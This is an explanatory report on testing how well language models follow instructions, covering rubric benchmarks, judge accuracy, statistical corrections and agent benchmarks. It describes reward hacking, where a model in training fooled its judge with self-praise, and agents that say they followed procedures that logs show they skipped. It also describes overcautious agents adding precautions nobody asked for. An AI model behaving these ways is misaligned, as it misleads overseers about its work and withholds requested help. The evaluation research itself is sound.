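LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF Leaderboard* lists a higher score, 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. It includes only one other model, also from Microsoft, so it is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

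These scores don't estimate how often the models satisfy ordinary users. He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had failed, which makes the benchmark harder than normal use. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, so a model rarely has to work out what an unclear request means. They graded only the last answer in each conversation, so a mistake the model made earlier affects the score only if it carries over into that answer.

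OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers. He and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts, and the two agreed on 86.4% of the criteria. This figure makes o3-mini look much more reliable at finding failures than it is, because most criteria in the comparison were met. The paper's other agreement figures imply that a judge who always answered "met" would have agreed with the experts on between 74% and 88% of the criteria. They also imply that o3-mini and the experts agreed on only about 46% of the criteria that at least one of them marked as not met.

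All-met scoring makes some of these errors worse. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect answer to a prompt with ten criteria would then pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Errors in the other direction raise scores, because an answer with one real failure passes if the judge misses it. When scores are near the top of the scale, it is therefore hard to tell how many of the missing points are due to the model and how many to the judge.

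### How accurate model judges are

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges themselves. Each of its 3,486 cases has an instruction, a real model's answer and one criterion, and the judge must decide whether the answer meets the criterion.

To select the cases, the researchers first had four model judges grade whole rubrics and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then judged each disputed criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case went into the easier set. If they still disagreed, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read their arguments and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the case went into the harder set; otherwise the researchers discarded it.

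The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

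GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the harder cases. This result doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary criteria, because Pan and colleagues had removed every case on which the first four judges easily agreed. The top score is suspect because o3 helped set the labels. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with only 85% of them, so a judge that scores around 85% may be as accurate as the labels allow. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

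How a tester uses a judge model matters almost as much as the choice of model. On a mixed sample of cases, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it graded the whole rubric at once without explaining its verdicts. Asking for reasons raised this to 70.4%, and grading one criterion at a time raised it further to 82.2%. AdvancedIF puts the whole rubric in one prompt, which is cheaper but probably less accurate.

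Pan and colleagues also had three judges grade the same answers from a small Qwen model on another benchmark. When the judges graded the whole rubric at once without giving reasons, the model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded each criterion separately and gave reasons, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even with the same benchmark and rubric.

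Judging tone was no harder than judging form for the four judges in this comparison, which is encouraging for instructions like "warm". They were right on 79% to 87% of criteria about tone, and on 67% to 87.5% of criteria about quantities, format and order. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about order. But the tone labels also come from models, so the tone scores measure how well the judges agree with other models, and only indirectly how well they agree with people. Where possible, it is better to use programs to check counts and order.

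### Biases that repeated judging won't remove

Some of a judge's errors are random, and asking several times reduces them. Huang and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-5.2 for this reason. But if a judge consistently misreads a criterion, it will probably do so all three times.

Model judges have several well-known biases. When a judge compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. Yoon and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a later version of AlpacaEval corrects for length. Self-praise in an answer can also influence its grade. A model that He and colleagues were training added statements like "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving it a high reward.

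A tester can look for such biases by changing answers in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, as in the mutation tests of checkers. Adding "This is a warm email that promises no refund" to the end of the delivery email makes it worse, so a judge that then rates it warmer is easy to fool.

Using different models as judges helps more than asking one model repeatedly. In a preliminary test by Pan and colleagues, four judges from several model families agreed with people on 96.6% of the cases where all four gave the same verdict. Where they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. So the tester can trust unanimous verdicts more and have a person read the disputed cases. A person still needs to check a small random sample of the unanimous cases, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

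Another option is to train a model specifically for judging. *IF-CRITIC* (2026) describes one that outperformed o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro as a judge of instruction following. For their own experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick on experts' verdicts. Its agreement with experts on single criteria rose only from 84.6% to 84.8%, but it became better at identifying criteria that an answer fails to meet. Because most criteria are met, overall accuracy barely reflects this improvement, and it makes o3-mini look better than it is for the same reason.

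### How far people agree with each other

A judge can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree among themselves. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 90% of emails warm. They would agree on 82% of emails even if each picked that 90% at random. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

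For *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of coding agents' instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, two people classified reviewers' comments on proposed changes to the files. They agreed closely on whether a comment raised a real concern (kappa 0.92), but less closely on what kind of concern it was (average kappa 0.72). Agreement was lower still for a few categories that depend heavily on judgment.

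These figures measure agreement about classifying comments. People may agree less about whether they would accept a piece of work, as METR found when maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their projects had already merged. For the delivery email, two of the owner's colleagues could grade the same 50 emails separately. If they often disagree about criterion 2, the tester should rewrite the criterion before assuming the judge is at fault.

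### What AI reviewers missed in instruction files

A judge with a rubric only has to answer the questions in it. Noticing a problem that nobody has listed is much harder, and the same November 2026 study tested whether coding agents could do it. Yang and colleagues collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about 446 proposed changes to instruction files. They then asked three coding agents to review each change, with access to the whole project but not the human comments. An agent got credit if its review raised a concern that people had raised, even in different words.

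OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, found 3.9% of the concerns. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%. The results by type, combined from the study's narrower categories, are:

| Type of concern | Human concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, contradictions and outdated facts | 551 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
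| Missing, vague or duplicated content | 835 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Whether agents will load and use the rule safely | 137 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Spelling, layout and structure | 76 | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether the rule belongs in the file at all | 370 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are blind to concerns that require a value judgment, such as whether a rule should exist. The last row partly supports this, since only one agent found any of the 146 complaints that a rule was trivial. But two agents did even worse on spelling and layout, which need hardly any judgment. OpenCode and Claude Code also each found 5 of the 98 complaints that a rule went too far, a slightly higher rate than their average.

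The totals are low partly because the test was strict. The agents got no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't raised, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the same concerns a second human reviewer would have found. Codex also wrote very short reviews in about a third of cases. Still, where the outcome was known, the change's author had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, so the missed concerns weren't just pedantry.

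OpenCode also praised one instruction file for its correct folder structure, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist. Some apparent errors are less clear. Two agents called Java 25 the latest version with long-term support, when a person had approved Java 21, and Yang and colleagues count this as a fabrication. Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the right verdict depends on the date.

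Testers should avoid relying on an open question like "Is anything wrong with this email?", because a model judge that applies specific criteria well may still fail to mention that the email gives an invented reason for the delay.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often a judge errs, the correction formula for checkers also works for the judge. Let *a* be the share of bad answers it accepts, *b* the share of good answers it rejects, and *p* the true share of good answers. Solving the earlier formula for *p* gives

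*p* = (observed pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good emails and 30% of bad ones, so *b* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.30. If it passes 60% of a model's emails, the estimate is

*p* = (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

So 14 points of the pass rate come from the judge's errors. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

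The result is only as precise as the two error rates. If the tester measured them on 100 good and 100 bad emails, and the judge then graded 1,000 new ones, the estimate is 46% plus or minus about 9 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the 30% error rate on bad emails. Having people label more bad emails would reduce it, while grading more emails with the judge would barely help.

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for the new emails as for the labeled ones. This assumption often fails when the tester changes models. A newer model may write bad emails that are more polished, and the judge may accept 45% of them instead of 30%. The same observed pass rate of 60% would then mean that only (0.60 − 0.45)/0.50 = 30% of the emails are good, while the old error rates would still give an estimate of 46%. An estimate below zero or above 100% can signal that the error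 rates don't apply, but a wrong estimate can also fall within the possible range, as this one does.

The formula also depends on the human labels being right. If hired annotators wrote the labels, it estimates what those annotators would accept, which may differ from what the owner would accept.

### Adding a human sample

Having people judge a random sample of the answers under test is safer, because the tester then doesn't have to rely on error rates measured on another set. Cheap checks can still help by sorting the answers into groups to sample from, which is called *stratified sampling*.

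Suppose a model writes 1,000 delivery emails, and 90% pass all the automatic checks. The owner reads 100 of the passes and would send 60 of them, then reads 50 of the failures and would send 10. Weighting each group by its share of all the emails gives

0.90 × 60/100 + 0.10 × 10/50 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 56%

To find the uncertainty, let *W* be a group's share of all the emails, *r* the acceptance rate in its sample and *n* the size of that sample. The standard error is the square root of the sum, over both groups, of *W*² × *r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*:

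√(0.9² × 0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.1² × 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.044

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the estimate is 56% plus or minus about 9 points.

Simply adding up the owner's verdicts would give 70 out of 150, or 47%. That is too low because failures make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the emails.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the passes. If the owner had read 137 passes and 13 failures, the margin would have been slightly under 8 points. Even a plain random sample of 150 emails would have given about 8. Reading 50 failures therefore makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, but it measures much better how often the checks reject an email the owner would send. The better choice depends on whether the tester also wants to improve the checks.

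### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general way to combine many machine judgments with a few human ones. The tester starts with the judge's average over all the answers. People then grade a random sample of the same answers, and the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's in that sample becomes a correction:

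estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 emails, and the owner reads a random 200 of them:

| | Owner accepts | Owner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 87 | 32 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 76 |

In this sample of 200 emails, the judge accepts 119 and the owner 92, a difference of 13.5 percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 60% gives an estimate of 46.5%, plus or minus 5.7 points. The owner's verdicts alone would give 46%, plus or minus 6.9 points. To get the same precision without the judge, the owner would have to read about 290 emails.

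The method works even if the judge is inaccurate. If the judge is too lenient, the correction removes the excess on average. But a poor judge makes the correction noisier, and the result can be less precise than the human sample alone. A later version therefore uses the data to estimate how much weight to give the judge's verdicts, and this weight falls toward zero as the verdicts become less informative. With a yes-or-no judge, the best weight gives the same answer as the stratified estimate, which splits the emails into the judge's passes and failures and weights each group. In this example, the margin shrinks to about 5.2 points.

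Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the judge gives more than a yes or no, such as a rating from 1 to 10. It also works with the difference between two models' scores. The basic method requires the sample that humans grade to be random. If the owner reads only the emails that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The method also can't fix human verdicts that are wrong, for example because the readers don't know why the owner wants to avoid promising refunds.

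### Training against a rubric

One objection is that a rubric is just another specification. The delivery rubric replaces "warm" with two narrower questions, much as the engineer replaced it with a list of words. If developers reward a model for meeting the rubric, it might learn to satisfy the questions without becoming more useful, as models did with the checkers.

He and colleagues report more favorable evidence. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 if an answer met every criterion in its rubric and 0 otherwise. A second model, trained on 20,000 to 30,000 prompts with rubrics written by experts, wrote the rubrics for about 10,000 training prompts. A third model, trained to imitate experts' verdicts, judged the answers.

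| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Arena Hard v0.1 (general requests) | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Arena Hard v2.0 (general requests) | 30.9% | 31.7% |

Arena Hard measures how often a model judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. Scores on it rose slightly after rubric training, whereas training Tülu 3 on checkers alone lowered its score on a similar test by 12 points. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the contrast doesn't prove that rubrics made the difference, but the rise does show that training against a specification needn't damage general answers. He et al. computed the final AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge scores with o3-mini instead of the judge used in training, so the gains are less likely to come from tricks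 that fool the training judge. The results come from a single training run.

The model did try to exploit the judge. When the judge was untrained, the model answered a request for a dragon-themed birthday invitation by writing one and then rewriting it repeatedly, while discussing how many exclamation points it had used. In response, He and colleagues trained the judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against strange additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

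These fixes partly support the skeptic, because the researchers could add the two criteria only after seeing what the model did. Their example of a good answer, an invitation written by the model with the trained judge, also has ten exclamation points when the user wanted only five, an error a one-line program would have caught.

Results from other groups suggest that the source of the rubric matters. *RubricBench* (2026) found that rubrics written by models, even the strongest ones, were considerably worse for grading than rubrics written by human experts. Surge AI trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 1,000 examples with expert-written rubrics, a kind of data it sells. This raised the share of criteria the model met on new examples from 57.9% to 73.4%. Surge notes that the new examples had the same writers, templates and judge as the training examples, so the model could have gained by exploiting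 the judge. The company therefore also tested the model on AdvancedIF, which it had helped to build, and on MultiChallenge.

The form of the reward also seems to matter, though the evidence is weak. Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.1% on AdvancedIF when trained with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% when rewarded for the share of criteria it met. AdvancedIF gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, which favors a model trained on the same rule. For an equal mix of the two rewards, He and colleagues reported an average of 55.7%, but their three category scores average 52.8%.

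The skeptic is right that a rubric is a specification. It can cover requirements that a short program can't check, but it still leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. An email could meet all three criteria for the delivery request and still blame the delay on a snowstorm that never happened. A tester can add criteria for this and other unstated requirements, but the list will never be complete.

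## Testing unstated requirements and instructions about how to work

Suppose the owner adds a sentence to the delivery request: "Read the last three emails we sent these customers before you write." Two assistants return the same 110-word email, but one opened all three old emails and the other opened none. No checker, rubric or human reader can tell the assistants apart from the email alone. The added sentence is a *process instruction*, an instruction about how to do the work, and the final answer may not show whether the assistant followed it.

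Graders miss violations of unstated requirements for a different reason. If the email promises delivery on Monday when nobody has given a new date, the mistake is visible in the text. But the request doesn't forbid making up a date, so someone who grades the email against the request alone has nothing to check the promise against.

To test either unstated requirements or instructions about how to work, the tester needs more than a prompt and an answer. Researchers have built small simulated environments, written down beforehand what the user would expect, and recorded what the model did.

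### A simulated phone

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tests agents on 205 scenarios set on an iPhone. A text file for each scenario lists the apps and settings, the actions available to the agent, the rules for what each action does, and the criteria for passing. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, using this file to work out the result of each action. The agent sees the user's request and the available actions. It doesn't see the rules, and it has to look up the current settings.

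The scenarios fall into four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | "Turn on Do Not Disturb", during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts may still need to get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | "Delete old documents to free up space" | Keep active projects and files with no backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor" | Take out internal comments about pricing |
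| Accessibility | 33 | "Help me set up video calling with my grandmother", from a user with impaired vision | Turn on high contrast, larger text and voice guidance |

An agent that takes "Delete old documents to free up space" literally might list the documents, sort them by age and delete the largest old ones. The phone reports success each time, because the designers wanted wrong actions to go through without a warning. The agent's final message accurately says that it deleted 14 old documents, but doesn't show whether one of them was the only copy of a thesis.

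A careful agent first finds out which files have a backup and which the user has marked as favorites, then deletes only old files that are backed up and unmarked. One of the paper's sample criteria requires the agent to check the backup status before it deletes anything, which a program could verify from the log of actions. But an agent could meet this criterion and still delete a file after learning that it has no backup, so the test also needs a criterion that every deleted file had a backup.

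An agent passes a scenario only if it meets all the criteria, usually three to five. GPT-5.2-pro did best of the 16 models, passing 99 of the 205 scenarios (48.3%). GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way, so the order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario, so it met some of the criteria in many of the scenarios it failed.

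Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures across all the models. Some agents acted without looking around first. Others turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. All the models date from early 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Why 48.3% is not a failure rate

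A language model drafted each scenario around an everyday request with a catch, and a leading model attempted it. After each success, the drafting model made the scenario harder, until an attempt failed or the process reached the maximum number of rounds. An author then revised the draft, and two experts reviewed it for hidden tricks and personal quirks. The scenario was included only if everyone agreed.

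A difficulty filter then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one met every criterion. These are sensible conditions for a benchmark, since they show that the scenario is solvable and that it separates stronger agents from weaker ones. But because the scenarios were selected for difficulty, as with AdvancedIF's hard prompts, the score doesn't measure how often an agent fails its user.

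If every leading model handles the same 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests and they all fail another 10, the filter discards those 960 and keeps the other 40. A model that passes 20 of the 40 scores 50% on the benchmark but handles 970 of the 1,000 requests. The gap could be larger or smaller with different numbers, and the real numbers can't be determined from the benchmark.

The filter can also distort comparisons, because at least five of the 16 models helped to decide which scenarios stayed in.

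The agent also couldn't ask the user anything, which matters when interpreting the score. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this as realistic for background tasks, where interruptions are unwelcome. But before an irreversible deletion, the best response is often a question the benchmark doesn't allow, such as "Three of these have no backup. Should I delete them too?"

### Asking instead of guessing

Several benchmarks, including τ-bench and UserBench, have a language model play the user, but they mostly score the finished task or how well the model being tested adapts to the user's preferences. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scores the questions that model asks. In each of 101 scenarios, someone wants a website and describes it in about 22 words. Annotators wrote these descriptions by removing details from a full specification, and they listed the 632 details they removed. The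 model being tested asks one question at a time, up to 20, and decides when to stop. The simulated user has the list and reveals a detail only when a question touches on it.

A simulated user may be more or less forthcoming than a real one, so the researchers replayed 33 real interviews, totaling 555 turns, with simulated replies in place of the real person's. The simulated user revealed something the real person had withheld in about 8% of cases, and withheld something the real person had revealed in about 13%. These error rates are low enough for comparing models, though the interviews covered only two businesses, a salon and a ski resort chain.

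The seven models did poorly. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the omitted details. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 questions and uncovered 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six questions and uncovered 8%. Letting the models reason in writing before each question made most interviews shorter but didn't reliably help them uncover more, and DeepSeek's share fell to 19%.

The models almost never asked about visual style. None uncovered more than about 1% of the omitted style details, which made up roughly a third of the list. A model that never asks about style can't uncover much more than two thirds of the list, however good its other questions are.

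How much this matters depends on how hard a wrong guess would be to fix. A model that picks blue for a website's header can change it to green in a minute, so many people would rather see a draft than answer questions about colors. Deleting the wrong documents may be irreversible. Jin and colleagues' coverage score counts both kinds of omission equally and doesn't penalize needless questions. For a 120-word email, the owner would probably put up with one question at most. A test of whether models ask clarifying questions should therefore include some requests that need none.

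### Inferring the need and saying too much

If the assistant can't ask the user what they need, it can try to infer this and look up the missing information. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated town. Someone who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may really want to know whether she is free to talk. Her location is public, but her availability and mood are hidden until the system looks them up. A language model first estimates, from 0 to 1, how far the literal question is from what the user may want. That estimate sets the maximum number of lookups, and the system also gets a list of suggested lookups.

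The test has 100 questions, each with a hidden need that the researchers wrote. A model judge scored from 0 to 1 how well each answer addressed that need:

| How the agent answered | Average coverage of the hidden need |
|---|---|
| Literal answer, no lookups | 0.223 |
| Lookups, but no separate estimate of the need | 0.733 |
| Full AURA system | 0.804 |
| AURA with the limit on lookups but no suggested lookups | 0.827 |

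The literal agent had no way to look anything up, so the jump from 0.223 to 0.733 can't be credited entirely to more thoughtful answers. Even if the agent had guessed why the user was asking, it couldn't have checked whether Lin Wei was free. The estimate itself added only about 0.07 to 0.09, and in a smaller test most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt. In the main test, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, both wrote and judged the answers.

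The human ratings are more useful for anyone designing a test. Eight people who could see the true state of the town compared AURA's answers with those from the agent that made lookups but no estimate. They rated AURA's answers, which were nearly twice as long, significantly lower on factual accuracy. The coverage score did not reflect this because it measures only whether an answer addresses the hidden need, so unsupported additions don't lower it. Li and colleagues accept the explanation that their system says more and a larger share of it is unsupported. For anyone who needs accurate answers, they suggest having the system state only what a lookup has returned.

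Likewise, a model writing the delivery email may correctly infer that customers will want to know when their order is coming, and then make up a delivery day, such as Monday.

### Comparing what agents say with what they do

Testing whether a model followed instructions about how to work requires a record that the model doesn't write. When an agent opens a file or runs a command, the software around it logs the call. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, May 2026) uses these logs to measure how often agents followed such instructions, and separately measures how often their text claimed that they had or would. The title refers to the difference between the two rates.

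In the main experiment, agents had 50 files to check and could read them one at a time or use a tool to process them in a batch. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions with the default wording but, according to the logs, followed it in none of them.

Compliance varied enormously with the kind of instruction. These are averages over six models, all from 2024 or 2025:

| Task | Instruction | Compliance |
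|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading | Read each file individually | 0% |
| Privacy first | Find personal data, mask it, then analyze | 4% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20% |
| Interleaved reporting | Read, report the findings, then go on | 63% |
| Audit trail | Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this to how developers train models. People who compare two answers see the text but not the steps behind it, so training rewards only what shows in the text. The results are consistent with this, since the two instructions with the highest compliance both ask for something the reader can see. A shortcut tool can't be the whole explanation, because agents skipped the masking in 96% of sessions on the privacy task, which had no batch tool. But the study didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards, so Shin's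 explanation remains a hypothesis.

The paper treats the 0% for sequential reading with too little caution. The figure comes from the default wording, which the paper quotes as "check these files". If the prompt contained no other instruction about method, an agent that used the batch tool broke no instruction. The paper also describes the task as reading each file individually and reports that agents agreed to do so, which suggests that the instruction appeared somewhere, but the description doesn't make this clear.

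When the wording was "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Adding "deadline tomorrow", which doesn't specify a method, raised compliance from 0% to 100% for three models. Because compliance depends so much on wording, these results don't support a general claim that models ignore process instructions, and testers should report the exact prompt with any compliance rate.

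Two of the remedies worked well. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7% in three models, though Llama reached only 24%. A single correction partway through made the agent comply in all 30 sessions that used the default wording.

Shin also tested whether people could detect the problem by reading. Nine people classified the text of 29 sessions. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 in which the agent had complied. Random guessing among the three labels would have identified about five, so the readers seem to have been too suspicious, as well as lacking information. Language models given the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average.

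The paper offers a proof that no reader could recover the gap from text alone. The proof assumes that the part of the behavior in question is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The language models' results also suggest that the text did contain some clues. The practical advice that testers should use a log where one exists doesn't depend on the proof.

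A log shows that an agent opened a file, but not that the contents affected its work. The 50 files therefore contained planted errors, and an agent that reports the error in file 37 must have processed that file. The owner's added instruction allows a similar test. One of the three old emails could say that the company will phone customers about any further delay. If the new email says that nobody will call, the assistant either didn't read the old one or didn't use it.

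### Process instructions and newer models

A more recent coding benchmark from Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) checks both the finished code and the log for 358 tasks. Of the 19 combinations of model and coding program tested, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline did best. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but completed the whole checklist, which averaged nearly ten items, in only 19.0% of tasks. The stricter score is slightly unfair, because an agent fails the task even if it rightly breaks a low-priority constraint to meet a more important one.

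Across seven other models, compliance averaged 72.4% for rules about dependencies and 66.6% for limits on which parts of the code to change. Compliance averaged 50.1% for instructions about workflow and 41.0% for those about reporting what the agent had done. Current agents follow many process instructions but are worse at those that require steps in a certain order or an honest account of the work.

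The model judge also had trouble with instructions about order and priority. It agreed with engineers on 89.4% of a sample of 480 items, but least often on those instructions. It sometimes accepted two steps in the wrong order because both eventually appeared. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the agent had acknowledged a constraint in its final report without acting on it, and the judge tended to be lenient. A program that compares times in the log avoids both mistakes. If the instruction is "reproduce the bug first", the program can check that the failing test ran before the first edit.

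### Who decides what the user meant

Any test of unstated requirements needs someone to say what the user expected, and the choice can change the verdict.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used **expert consensus**. It works well for expectations that nearly everyone shares, such as not losing the only copy of a document, but it is weaker where people's circumstances differ. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent fails unless it switches to mono audio, so that neither person misses half the sound, and centers the left-right balance, which is set well to the right. Switching to mono is clearly right. But the balance is an accessibility setting, and a user with weaker hearing in one ear may have moved it on purpose, so three people who agree about what users generally want could still be wrong about this user.

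**The user's later verdict** avoids that problem. The owner knows why the email matters and can say whether it is fit to send. But the owner judges after seeing the result, and may reject it for a reason nobody, including the owner, had thought of beforehand. The verdict also covers only what the user notices. The user may not notice a missing document for months, and may never notice a skipped reading step. For agents that change files or settings, the tester should show the user a list of the agent's actions before asking for a verdict.

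**Users' corrections** come from ordinary use, so no one has to organize a study to collect them. A user who writes "Take out Monday, we don't have a date yet" identifies the mistake and explains it. Silence is harder to interpret, because the user may be satisfied, may have fixed the email by hand, or may have missed the mistake. Some corrections are new requests, as when the owner reads a good 110-word email and asks for 80 words, and these don't show that the model misunderstood. A fair way to judge a correction is to ask whether a competent colleague with the same information would have known what the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewers applied a similar standard to hidden requirements in coding tests.

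These sources can be combined. Experts can set the rules for serious and irreversible harm, because a user's complaint would come too late. Users can decide matters of taste and purpose. When users making the same request would want different things, the tester should not treat any single reading as correct, and can give credit to a model that asks for clarification.

### Cases where the literal reading is right

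If every scenario in a benchmark has an unstated requirement, an agent can do well by always suspecting one. The instructions that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave their drafting model show how easily this goes too far. One of their examples is "Turn on Low Power Mode", which they suggest the agent should perhaps do only if the battery is below some level. Nearly everyone who types that wants the mode on, so an agent that declines because the battery is at 80% has misread a clear request. Expert review was meant to remove unreasonable scenarios, but a benchmark built entirely from requests with unstated requirements still can't measure how often an agent infers one that isn't there.

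The remedy is to pair each scenario with a second one in which the plain reading is right. In the second deletion scenario, the request is worded the same, but every old document has a backup and none is a favorite. The agent should check the documents, find no problem and delete them without refusing or asking about each file.

Suppose a tester has 50 such pairs. Agent A handles 45 of the requests with a catch but only 20 of the plain ones, because it keeps adding precautions nobody wanted. Agent B handles 35 of the requests with a catch and 44 of the plain ones. A would rank first on a test made only of requests with a catch. But if 95% of real requests are plain, A would satisfy about 43% of them all and B about 87%. The tester should report the two rates separately, since the real mix is usually unknown and missing a few of the catches may do far more harm than any number of needless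 precautions.

The delivery request can be varied in the same way, by changing what the assistant can find in the company's order system and what the owner says about a new date:

| Order system | Addition to the request | Right response | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new date | None | Give no date | "Your order will arrive on Monday" |
| Monday, confirmed | "Tell them when it will arrive" | Say Monday | Leaves out the date, or gives another one |
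| Monday, not yet confirmed | "Tell them when it will arrive" | Ask the owner, or make clear that Monday isn't certain | Promises Monday |
| Monday, confirmed | "Don't give a new date yet" | Give no date | Says Monday because customers would want to know |

A model that never mentions dates passes the first and last versions and fails the second, while a model that always supplies a date does the opposite. The table deliberately omits the case where Monday delivery is confirmed and nothing is added to the request. Some owners would be glad to see the date in the email and others would want to announce it themselves, so the tester should ask this owner before deciding on the right answer.

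Once the owner has settled these cases, a program can do part of the checking. In the first and last versions, it can flag any email that names a day other than Friday, though it would miss phrases like "early next week".
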